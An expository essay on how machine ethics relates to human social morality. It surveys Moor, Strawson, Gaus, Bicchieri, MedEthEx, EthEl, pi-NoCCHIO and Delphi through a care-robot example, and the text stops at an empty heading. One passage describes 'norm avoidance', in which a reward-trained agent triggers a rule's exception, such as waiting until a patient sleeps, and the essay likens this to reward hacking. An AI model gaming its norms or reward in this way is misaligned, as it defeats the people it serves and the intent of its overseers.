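# How machine ethics relates to human social morality

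## Machine ethics, social morality and three senses of grounding

Machine ethics is the study and construction of artificial systems that take moral considerations into account. Such a program or robot is called an artificial moral agent, whether or not it can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does, as an adult human can. Social morality consists of the rules of conduct that members of a society expect of each other and enforce through blame, praise and sanctions. People who build artificial moral agents need a source of moral content, and the rules people already live by are an obvious one. Whether machine ethics can rest on social morality depends a good deal on what "rest on" means.

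Machine ethics took shape as a field in the mid-2000s. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, separated it from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers rather than what the machines themselves do. They put off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and asked only how to get one to act as if it were a moral agent. Even this is difficult, because nobody has a specification for moral conduct as clear as winning games is for a chess computer or cleaning floors is for a robot vacuum cleaner, and people disagree about what such a specification should include. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, took the main concern of the field to be building autonomous systems that uphold the ethical values of the society around them. They also mentioned an alternative, a moral theory exclusively for machines.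 The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his science fiction.

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A care robot looks after an elderly woman who lives alone. It brings her medication every evening, and her family relies on it for news of her. One evening she refuses the tablets and asks the robot not to tell her family. She understands what she is refusing. Missing one dose will do little harm, but missing a week's doses might do a lot. The robot could remind her later, keep quiet, or alert her daughter or doctor, and it could be open or evasive with her about what it will do.

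### Four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor sorted ethical machines into four kinds in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) and again, with more examples, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. So are the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, has to pay out the right amount and often limits daily withdrawals. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is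 the robots in Asimov's stories, which consult the three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The standard example is a normal adult human.

The care robot could belong to any of the first three kinds, depending on how its designers build it. With only a timer and a tablet dispenser, it is an ethical impact agent. If they add an automatic message to the family after every missed dose, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. The designers have settled the conflict between privacy and health in advance, and the woman's request makes no difference. An explicit ethical agent would treat her request as a reason, weigh it against the risk to her health, and be able to explain its decision.

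Moor wanted machine ethics to aim at explicit ethical agents, because he thought full agency was too much to hope for and implicit agency was not enough. He still called such machines futuristic in 2009. Large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to continue text and respond to it) now discuss cases like this one fluently, which makes it more pressing to know what would count as discussing them well. Moor proposed asking the machine for justifications and assessing those. He thought comparing its verdicts with human ones was less credible, since humans so often disagree.

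The boundaries are less firm than the list suggests. Moor allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. Wandmacher argues in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency* (2016) that the weaker "agents" are not agents at all. Even if he is right, "artificial moral agent" can still be used as the name of a type of machine.

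Moor's scheme classifies machines one at a time, by their effects, design or inner workings. This is a more important limit for relating machine ethics to social morality, because a rule that people hold each other to is not a feature of any single agent. Much of the difficulty in linking the two comes from this.

### Social morality

*Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (Strawson 1961) begins with a deliberately thin conception of morality as the observance of rules of a kind that any society needs in order to exist. Its basic element is the "socially sanctioned demand", which falls on a person merely because she belongs to the society, holds some position in it or stands in some relation to another member. Duty is not mysterious on this view, because duties go with being a parent or a soldier. Strawson cites a professor who said that for him, being moral was behaving like a professor.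 Groups also overlap, so one person can be under several sets of demands at once. If a human nurse were in the care robot's place, her profession would expect confidentiality, the family would expect to hear the truth, and almost everyone would expect her to help a person who may come to harm.

Strawson thinks the thin conception is useful but inadequate. The power behind a demand may belong only to the dominant part of society. Someone with no foothold in that part, and no interest that the system protects, may have to comply, but Strawson denies that this is anything like a moral obligation. His extreme case is a slave. If the master is also subject to demands in the slave's interest, and recognises them, we are at least a step closer to saying that the slave too may have moral obligations.

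He therefore adds two conditions. First, a demand on someone is a moral demand only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on others in her interest. Second, people in general must genuinely acknowledge at least some of others' claims on them. One hypocrite can benefit from a moral system without caring about it, but if everyone were a hypocrite, there would be no moral system to benefit from. The second condition is harder for machines to meet. A robot that merely complies is like the hypocrite in that it acknowledges no claims, although it need not be deceiving anyone.

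Moral systems can differ widely in their detailed rules, but Strawson expects almost any of them to contain some duty of mutual aid, some duty not to injure, some form of honesty, and the abstract virtue of justice. By justice he means that anyone who insists on their own claims must also acknowledge the reciprocal claims of others.

Half a century later, Gerald Gaus wrote a long book on social morality, *The Order of Public Reason* (2011). His *Précis* summarises social morality as providing rules on which people must act and which give one person the standing to make authoritative demands of another. Gaus emphasises the person making the demand. Moral demands reach us through other people, and a neighbour who thinks you have broken a moral rule will not just walk away when you ignore him. Gaus finds it puzzling that one person could have this authority over another if people are free and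 equal and disagree deeply about what matters in life. He answers that the authority is legitimate only where each person has reason, by her own standards, to endorse the rule; otherwise, some people are using the idea of morality to rule the lives of others.

### Law, convention, ideals and what is right

Law is the institution most like social morality, but it has codified rules and formal sanctions, whereas someone who breaks an informal rule faces gossip, open censure or ostracism. Legal and moral demands often coincide, and Strawson treats the way law holds a society together as a coarse model of how moral demands hold groups together in general. The two can also differ. A privacy statute might protect a carer from any penalty for keeping the patient's secret, but her neighbours might still blame her for it.

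Conventions, such as the rule about which side of the road to drive on, solve a different sort of problem. Once everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left, so self-interest is enough to keep the rule going, whereas following a moral rule typically means giving something up.

Strawson mainly contrasts social morality with personal ideals, which are pictures of a good life, such as devotion to duty, personal honour, ascetic retreat or an "exquisite sense of the luxurious". The same person may be drawn to several ideals that conflict, and may even want other people to live out ideals that she does not follow herself. These ideals guide some of the most important choices anyone makes, but they are not demands that members of a society make on each other. The woman in the example may refuse her tablets out of a lifelong ideal of independence. That ideal can explain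 her refusal, and even make it admirable, but it does not entitle anyone to expect the same of the patient next door. Similarly, a designer who builds his own picture of a well-lived old age into a care robot has implemented a personal ideal rather than a requirement of social morality.

The remaining distinction is between what a society accepts and what is in fact right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates two senses of "morality". In the descriptive sense, it refers to a code of conduct that a society or group puts forward, or that an individual accepts for herself. An anthropologist can describe a morality in this sense and think it appalling. The entry defines morality in the normative sense as a code that anyone who met certain conditions of intellect and will would accept. These conditions almost always include rationality.

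Gaus's social morality has a foot in each. Gaus (2013), in *On Theorizing About Public Reason*, holds that a moral duty to do something truly exists in a society at a given time if and only if three things hold:

1. An actual social rule there imposes the duty.
2. That rule has the features of a moral rule, such as generality and publicity.
3. All members of the society can endorse it.

An accepted rule that fails the third condition creates no real duty, and neither does an admirable rule that nobody follows, because people cannot yet rely on it in dealing with each other. Gaus compares the unfollowed rule to a blueprint, which cannot do what the finished thing does. Bistagnino (2013), in *Gerald Gaus and the Task of Political Philosophy*, argues that this position is unstable because it rests on rejecting the distinction between the descriptive and the normative. Gaus replies that there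 is no precarious balance to keep, since the rules that pass are a subset of the moral rules a society has. Neither of them thinks a rule is right just because it is in force.

### What makes a rule a social norm

Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), offers a practical test for whether a particular rule is in force, which these pieces by Strawson and Gaus do not. On her account, a social norm exists when enough people know of a rule, know that it applies to a certain type of situation, and have a *conditional preference* for following it. They prefer to conform provided they believe that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to (a normative expectation).

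Suppose a home nurse keeps her patients' secrets. She is following a social norm if she would stop on learning that every other nurse tells patients' families, or that nobody minds if nurses do. If she would keep the secrets anyway, she is following a moral rule in Bicchieri's sense, for which expectations about others are not necessarily crucial. Much of social morality consists of social norms that people enforce by blaming those who break them, though some people follow the same rules unconditionally.

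Watching behaviour is not enough to identify a norm. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth in the morning, but this is only a shared habit, because they would do it whatever they expected of others. A norm can also shape people's lives even though an observer would hardly ever see anyone obey it. Bicchieri gives the example of a norm of reciprocity among the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help and put them in debt.

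Bicchieri connects social norms with situations in which interests conflict but everybody could gain by cooperating. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. If each instead prefers to cooperate on condition that the other does, cheating is no longer the best reply to cooperation, and there are two stable outcomes, one in which both cooperate and one in which both cheat. Which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other, and if people stop expecting cooperation, they go back to looking after themselves. Confidentiality has something of this structure. A nurse can avoid an argument by telling the family, but if all nurses did so, patients would stop confiding in them.

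Because social norms depend on expectations, they can persist after the people who follow them stop believing in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a survey in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. This matters when collecting moral data for a machine, because asking people what they personally think is right can produce different answers from asking what they believe others expect. A survey of personal views does not measure a social norm.

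### Source, justification, participation

The claim that a machine's ethics is "grounded in" social morality can mean three things. In the *source* sense, the machine's principles come from a society's norms, for instance because engineers copied them from a code of nursing practice or trained a model on people's verdicts. In the *justification* sense, it is right for the machine to act on these norms at least partly because a society holds to them. In the *participation* sense, the machine itself takes part in the practice of social morality. It responds to what others expect, makes and meets demands, and is an appropriate target for blame when it fails. A machine's ethics can be grounded in one of these senses but not another, as the care robot shows.

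If the robot's makers train it, with perfect accuracy, on the customs of a community in which grown sons decide about their mothers' treatment and the mothers have no say, it will inform the son within the minute. Its rule comes from social morality as that community practises it. But the woman has no place in the group that makes the demands, and she has every reason to reject the rule, so the custom fails both Strawson's test for a moral demand and Gaus's third condition. Such discriminatory norms are fairly common, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that harmful norms can persist.

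Conversely, a robot's rule could have a justification in social morality without being drawn from it. A team of engineers might derive a rule of confidentiality from Kant without asking what nurses do, and it might happen to match a rule that everyone in the patient's society follows and can endorse. On Gaus's conditions, the duty of confidentiality is real in that society, partly because of its social standing, and that duty could justify the robot's rule.

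If a robot learns its rules from good nursing practice, in a society where that practice deserves its standing, the rules have both a sound source and a sound justification. It still does not follow that the robot takes part in the practice. Charisi and colleagues point out that a person who behaves ethically has her own motivation to do so, while an artificial agent's motivation comes from its designers, users and regulators. A robot with a fixed rule also fails Bicchieri's test, because it would keep secrets even if every nurse in the country stopped doing so. Its discretion, like tooth-brushing, does not depend on other people's expectations.

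Blame is a further obstacle. Gaus, drawing on Strawson's later essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), treats resentment as a response to ill will in someone who could have seen that she ought not to act as she did. The daughter may well be furious that the robot kept quiet, but it is doubtful that the robot had any ill will for her to resent. De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson's Account of Morality and its Implications for Central Themes*, argue that Strawson's theory of responsibility cannot be separated from his 1961 account of morality. If they are right, a machine that nobody can properly blame is at best a marginal member of the practice, however well it behaves.

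Participation in a social practice guarantees neither that a participant's conduct is justified nor that her principles originate in that practice. A clerk who takes bribes because his colleagues do, and because they would think him a fool or a danger if he refused, is participating fully in a social norm, but this does not justify the bribes. A machine that could adjust to its colleagues' expectations in the same way would be open to the same corruption. A participant can also bring her principles from elsewhere. A nurse who arrives from abroad with firm views on confidentiality can argue with her new colleagues, take their criticism, and hold them to the rules they share, without having learned her views from them.

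## Writing moral rules into a single machine

The most direct way to give a machine moral principles is to write them into its program. In this approach, which researchers call top-down, the designers supply general principles and the program works out what they require in a particular case. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns how to behave from examples or by trial and error. Many systems mix the two. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 48 ethical machines that researchers had built or had described closely enough for someone else to build. Most of their designers began with moral philosophy, and few began by asking what people in a society expect of each other, so social norms tend to enter these machines indirectly.

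### Adding up pleasure

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson started with the theory that looks easiest to compute. According to hedonistic act utilitarianism, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. Their program Jeremy advises a person who is choosing between actions. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, list three inputs for each person affected: the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure, its duration and its probability. The calculation multiplies the three and adds up the products:

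*total net pleasure = sum over everyone affected of (intensity × duration × probability)*

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) presents a simpler version that leaves out duration. The user rates each person's pleasure on a five-point scale from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2.

Suppose the care robot used Jeremy to decide whether to tell the daughter about the refused tablets. Telling her would very likely make the woman very unhappy (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6) and very likely please the daughter somewhat (1 × 0.8 = 0.8), for a total of −0.8. Keeping quiet would very likely please the woman somewhat (1 × 0.8 = 0.8) and not affect the daughter, so the robot keeps quiet. But each further relative who would like to know adds 0.8 to the total for telling. The options tie with three relatives, including the daughter,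 and with four the robot tells them all.

The woman's claim to decide who hears about her health is just as strong with four relatives as with one. Anderson and colleagues gave up the theory for a similar reason, which is that it can permit violating one person's rights whenever enough others benefit. In their example, it permits killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Social norms affect Jeremy's answer only through people's feelings. If the woman resents a breach of confidence, Jeremy counts her resentment as displeasure, but it gives no weight to the rule of confidentiality itself.

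### Learning to weigh duties

The Andersons turned next to W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that we have several *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and not doing harm. Each is binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, beyond consulting one's intuition. The Andersons proposed to collect cases on which ethicists agree and let a machine-learning program find a principle that fits them.

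Their program MedEthEx does this for one medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. Scores for the first two run from −2 (a serious violation) to 2 (full satisfaction). For autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the worker thinks the decision is fully autonomous and 1 if she does not. A fully autonomous decision rests on sufficient understanding and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

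The scales allow 18 cases, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. The scores below are for harm, good and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, on long-standing religious grounds | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| A drug that would only ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
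| Chemotherapy that would add some months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for if-then rules that cover all the correct verdicts and none of their reversals. The resulting principle, which also covered the other 14 cases, is that a refusal should be challenged if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to prevent harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

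Anderson and colleagues deny that a weighted sum of the scores could capture how the duties relate, and their own cases support this, although *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) describes the system as computing one. In the antibiotic case, a three-point advantage in autonomy outweighs four points of harm and four of lost benefit. If the scores were added with any positive weights, half that advantage would outweigh half those losses, and so would a two-point advantage. But in the chemotherapy case, two points of harm and two of lost benefit outweigh a two-point advantage in autonomy. The learned principle contains a threshold, so once a refusal counts as fully autonomous, no amount of harm to the patient justifies challenging it.

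EthEl applies this approach to a machine that acts instead of advising. It decides when to remind a patient about medication and when to notify an overseer, typically a doctor. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes running it on Nao, a small humanoid robot that can walk to the patient, bring the medication and email the overseer. The overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm and the greatest loss of benefit that missing it could cause, and how long each would take to occur. The robot recalculates its duty scores as time passes.

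The care robot's choice can be scored on MedEthEx's scales, with "notify" in place of "try again". If the robot treats the woman's refusal as less than fully autonomous, its decision depends on how long she has gone without her tablets. After one missed dose, she suffers no real harm and loses only a small benefit, so notifying scores 0, 1, −1 and keeping quiet scores 0, −1, 1. These scores match those for the patient who believed the rumours, and the robot keeps quiet. After several days, some harm becomes likely. Notifying then scores 1, 1, −1 and keeping quiet scores −1, −1, 1, as in the chemotherapy case, and the robot contacts the doctor. If the robot instead treats her refusal as fully autonomous, keeping quiet scores 2 on autonomy and the robot never contacts anyone, even if she is likely to die.

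The robot's response therefore depends almost entirely on how it classifies the refusal. The woman understands what she is refusing and nobody is pressing her, so she has a good claim to full autonomy. Yet Anderson and Anderson drop the condition about autonomy when they state Nao's principle, and that condition decides whether a clear-headed patient can keep her secret. As stated, the principle has the robot challenge the patient whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely set back her welfare, although it assumes that she is a competent adult.

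The scores are also matters of judgement. A later robot in Anderson and Anderson (2017) has six actions and seven duties, including keeping itself ready for work. For this robot, notifying scores −2 on autonomy and a warning scores −1. *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (Hooker and Kim, 2018) also uses −2 for notifying when it reconstructs the medication case. That score doesn't change the verdict on a single missed dose, but it might change the verdict in a closer case.

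Social norms enter MedEthEx through the choice of duties and the verdicts. The duties come from Beauchamp and Childress's principles of biomedical ethics, which include respect for autonomy partly because medicine had recently moved away from paternalism. A program based on medical norms from a few generations earlier might not have included this duty. The verdicts come from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's ethicist. The Andersons prefer experts because they do not want machines to copy ordinary human conduct.

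Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objects that it is unclear what makes anyone an ethical expert, and that moral decisions must be justified in terms of the interests of the people they affect, here the patients, their relatives and their carers. She also thinks three duties are too few, since they leave out dignity and data privacy, and the woman asked for privacy. Misselhorn would interview the people concerned about their values, then have each robot present test scenarios to its user and adapt to her answers. That would probably serve the woman better than EthEl does. But it would also move the robot away from social morality, because one user's ranking of autonomy over health is closer to what Strawson calls a personal ideal than to a demand that she and her daughter could make on each other.

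Hooker and Kim doubt the experts on different grounds, arguing that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. They concede in a footnote that the review they cite examined whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not whether their intuitions are reliable. They also imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please ten thousand shareholders. If each shareholder's gain counts for one point, the system must score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, but at only −2 if there is a single shareholder. The objection works against a system that adds up points, but a principle with thresholds could protect the manager however many people stood to gain, if someone had included a training case that required this protection.

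### Ruling actions out

The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya use logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and if-then rules and the computer derives what follows from them. Their agent starts with a goal and a set of candidate actions, and searches for actions that would achieve the goal. This is a form of *abduction*, a term that more commonly means finding the best explanation for an observation. The agent then discards every candidate that breaks an *integrity constraint*, a rule that certain things must not be true together. If several candidates remain, it compares their consequences and picks the one it ranks highest, for instance by a utility function.

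Suppose the care robot's goal is to get the woman to take her medication. It could remind her in an hour, call her daughter, call the doctor, or crush the tablets into her soup. A constraint against deceiving a competent patient rules out hiding the tablets in her soup, however well that would work. A constraint against telling relatives what she has asked to keep private rules out calling her daughter. A reminder has most of the benefit of calling the doctor and is less intrusive, so the robot chooses to remind her in an hour.

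Pereira and Saptawijaya also allow for new rules. The clinic might send an instruction to report any second missed dose of this drug to the doctor, even if the patient objects. The program lets the new rule override the older ones where they conflict and applies the older ones everywhere else. It can also store its decisions for quick reuse and re-examine them later, which is how Pereira and Saptawijaya model the way people combine fast moral reactions with slow deliberation.

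Social norms can enter a machine as constraints or as updates, but either way a person has to add them and revise them when expectations change.

The order of the steps matters, because a large enough payoff can never bring back an action that a constraint has excluded. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) argues against trying to get the same conduct from rewards alone. Its example is a hospital robot that looks after three patients. One patient needs resuscitation now, and the robot has enough power to do it but not to get back to its charger afterwards. If the robot expects enough emergencies later, it may maximise total reward by leaving this patient and recharging. Baum and colleagues think people who saw this would stop trusting the robot, and that people want firm guarantees, which social norms, moral norms and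 law should supply. A utilitarian could reply that the loss of trust should be counted in the total. Baum and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a full moral agent, but they do not think current machines are anywhere near being one.

### Double effect and the looping track

Pereira and Saptawijaya's best-known constraint comes from the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm may be permissible as a side effect of pursuing a good aim but not as the means to it. Their test cases are versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one man.

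To tell a means from a side effect, the program checks whether the goal would have failed had the harm not occurred. The method follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's treatment of causation, without the probabilities. The program first infers the background conditions that explain its observations and holds them fixed. It then changes the causal model just enough to remove the harm and checks whether the goal still comes about. In the case with an ordinary side track, the five would still be safe if the trolley had missed the man, so his death is a side effect and diverting the trolley passes the test. Bombing civilians to terrorise a population fails because the plan works only through the harm.

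In Judith Jarvis Thomson's Loop case, the side track bends back towards the five people, and only the heavy body of the man on it stops the trolley from reaching them. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving the five, so the doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

Many philosophers still think diverting the trolley is permissible. Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect allows this by distinguishing between acting *in order to* bring about an effect and acting *because* it will occur. On her account, the person at the switch turns the trolley away from the five. She would have no reason to do so if it would loop back and kill them anyway, so she acts because the man will be hit, but not in order to hit him. In the Loop-Push case, the looping track is empty and she also has to push a man onto it. The only purpose of the push is to get him hit, so the doctrines of double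 and triple effect both forbid it.

The program separates the two cases with a further counterfactual about pushing.

| | Loop | Loop-Push |
|---|---|---|
| If the trolley had not hit the man, would the five have died? | Yes | Yes |
| If nobody had pushed the man, would the trolley have missed him? | No, he was already there | Yes |
| Verdict of double effect | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Verdict of triple effect | Permissible | Impermissible |

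The program reproduces the intended verdicts, but its second question only approximates Kamm's distinction. Kamm is concerned with the agent's reasons, whereas the program checks whether the agent did something extra to put the man in harm's way. A person who recognised an old enemy on the looping track and diverted the trolley to kill him would pass the program's check.

Pereira and Saptawijaya compare their results with experiments by the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues (2007), who put such dilemmas to demographically diverse groups of people. By their account, the groups made similar judgements about what is permissible, these judgements were consistent with double effect, and most people could not justify them. The program's verdicts on the trolley cases matched. In the Loop case, however, they report that people's judgements fit triple effect and so conflict with double effect.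 Since the program can run either doctrine, the agreement on Loop is a reason to prefer the triple-effect setting but does little to confirm the method.

A match in verdicts does not show that people reason as the program does, because other principles could give the same answers on a handful of cases. Hauser's subjects also reported their own judgements, which do not by themselves reveal a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. People who cannot state the principle of double effect can hardly demand that others follow it, although they may well blame someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley.

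### Letting the situation select the norms

Trolley problems state all the relevant facts, but in ordinary life a person first has to recognise which norms apply. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), the psychologist Bertram Malle suggests that people may know more norms than words, and that they cope because cues in a situation activate the right set. For example, we usually know without thinking whether speaking up in a conversation would be rude. Malle has developed this idea with Matthias Scheutz and Joseph Austerweil under the name "norm networks". A robot would recognise a place, a role or an object, which would activate the connected norms as constraints on its plans, so it would not have to search one long list of rules. When the care robot was alone with its patient, norms about privacy and medication would be active. A call from the doctor, but not from the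 daughter, would add a norm about answering clinical questions.

Malle describes two ways for a robot to acquire such norms. It could observe regularities in behaviour and how people react when someone breaks them, since stronger reactions suggest stricter rules. People could also tell it the rules, but it would have to store each rule with its context, because most instructions apply only in the context where they are given. Watching reactions brings a robot much closer to social morality than MedEthEx's consultation of bioethicists, because blame is evidence of what people expect of each other. The practical difficulty is finding enough blame to observe. Malle suggests using films and television, with people helping to categorise what the robot sees, but screenwriters choose conflicts for their dramatic value, and few films are about everyday problems such as a patient missing a tablet.

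Malle argues that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. This is a reasonable account of where the norms come from, but it does less to justify them, as the example of the community in which sons decide for their mothers shows. Children can grow up to reject some of what they learned, and Malle's proposal includes nothing comparable for robots.

### Training an agent under supervision

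In recent work, designers often train the agent instead of programming its choices. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, compares such an agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward and needs Jiminy Cricket to tell him right from wrong. In his system, π-NoCCHIO, the cricket's role is filled by advisors who represent the people with a stake in the agent's behaviour. In an earlier design that he builds on, these stakeholders included the user, the police and the manufacturer.

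For each norm, the advisors give arguments about whether it applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can defeat that exception and restore the norm. For the care robot, danger to the woman's life might suspend the rule of confidentiality, and the fact that her doctor already knows might reinstate it. A supervising component settles the arguments and reports violations to the learner, which takes them into account as it pursues its task. Because writing these arguments by hand is laborious, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data. He tested the supervised agents in small simulated worlds, very different from a care setting, where a taxi has to do its job without breaking rules such as a ban on speeding.

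Alcaraz also identifies a problem he calls *norm avoidance*. If a norm has exceptions, an agent that gets more reward when the norm does not apply may learn to bring about the exception. For example, if the care robot is rewarded for every report the family receives, and must ask the woman before sending one unless she is asleep, it may learn to wait until she dozes off. This breaks no rule, but a nurse who did it would be in trouble. Alcaraz likens norm avoidance to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and he proposes ways to reduce it. Human norms are partly protected against this because the people who enforce them can blame someone for evading a rule as well as for breaking it.

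Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more basic worry in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. Designers who work with explicit norms typically stipulate that the norms are moral, then call the agent moral if it complies. Compliance is a clear standard of success, but it does not show whether the norms deserve to be followed. Where human feedback alone shapes the agent, they add, the best available justification for its behaviour is that it maximised the agent's reward. Alcaraz's explicit arguments improve on this because a person can see which argument suspended a norm and dispute it.

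### Exceptions and the people who write them

Dyoub and colleagues treat ethical rules as defaults, which hold unless an exception applies, and logic programs can represent defaults well. But it is hard to know in advance what the exceptions might be. Suppose the woman refuses her tablets because they are the wrong colour, and the pharmacy has made a mistake. The robot should check the packet. EthEl's three duties cover harm in general, but its overseer has entered only the harm from not taking the medication, so the longer she sensibly refuses, the more strongly its duties favour overriding her.

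Misselhorn connects this with the frame problem, originally a technical puzzle about how a reasoning program can tell what an action leaves unchanged. The wider problem is that almost any new information could turn out to be relevant. She follows the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons in concluding that principles without exceptions cannot capture all of morality, though they may capture part of it. A robot that does one job in one kind of place needs a smaller part of morality than a person does, which is the best argument for building explicit rules into machines like EthEl.

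Even a complete set of rules would need someone to choose it. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, whose work Dyoub and colleagues review, used a theorem prover to compare several ethical codes for two hospital robots. One patient depended on life support and another on very expensive pain medication. Under the harshest code, the robots would end the first patient's life so that five others could have his organs, and would delay the second patient's medication to save money. Under the most benevolent code, they would do neither. The prover can prove which outcome each code leads to, which is useful if a hospital wants guarantees, but someone still has to decide which outcome is acceptable.

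The Andersons' answer is to let machines make autonomous decisions only where ethicists agree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) argue that we are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat each other. That seems right for many of a care robot's tasks, since hardly anyone thinks it should ignore a resident in distress. But Hooker and Kim, like Tolmeijer and colleagues, point out that declining to act is itself a choice with moral consequences. If ethicists disagree about whether the daughter should know the secret, a robot that does nothing keeps it from her, while referring the question to the family would reveal it.

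## Learning moral judgement from people's verdicts

MedEthEx learned its principle from four cases, each consisting of a few numbers and a verdict that ethicists accepted. Other researchers have trained machines to find whatever patterns exist in large collections of cases judged by ordinary people. This approach uses data closer to social morality, but makes it harder to know what the machines have learned.

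### From Guarini's networks to Delphi

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini described small neural networks he had trained to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. A neural network is a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs fit the examples it is given. Guarini wanted to test a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that people can learn to judge moral cases without using principles. The networks could classify new cases although he had given them no rule. But Guarini thought that principles best explain how people reclassify cases, for instance when someone notices that two of her verdicts conflict and gives one up.

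Delphi applied the same idea on a much larger scale. The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021 with a public website, and social media users began posting its answers almost at once, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). Its training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, has 1.7 million examples, most of them from a dataset called Social Chemistry (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). For that dataset, crowd workers read situations from sources such as the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?" and the advice column Dear Abby, and wrote short rules of thumb about them, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5am.

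Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules of thumb. Software generated more examples from them by turning statements into questions, adding context and reversing judgements, so the Norm Bank has far fewer separate human judgements than examples. Jiang and colleagues then took a language model with 11 billion weights, which already did well on commonsense questions, and trained it to assign a higher probability to the recorded verdict for each situation. The trained model outputs a label (good, bad or discretionary) and a short phrase such as "it's rude" for a situation typed by the user.

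Jiang and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8% for Delphi, which is the share of its answers that a majority of three crowd workers found plausible, averaged over two kinds of question. When Delphi had to choose among the three labels, it agreed with the dataset 80.4% of the time, compared with 40.6% for always giving the most common label. They contrast the 92.8% with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, but GPT-3 got that score without any examples in its prompt. With thirty examples, it reached 82.8%.

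Delphi also handled changes of context fairly well. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On 259 situations that Jiang and colleagues wrote to test this ability, it scored 88.7%, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%.

Delphi's mistakes were often strange. According to Nautilus, it labelled becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. It also labelled drinking soy milk bad if you are allergic to soy, which is sound advice but not really a moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi is inconsistent and has pervasive social biases.

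### The objection to averaged verdicts

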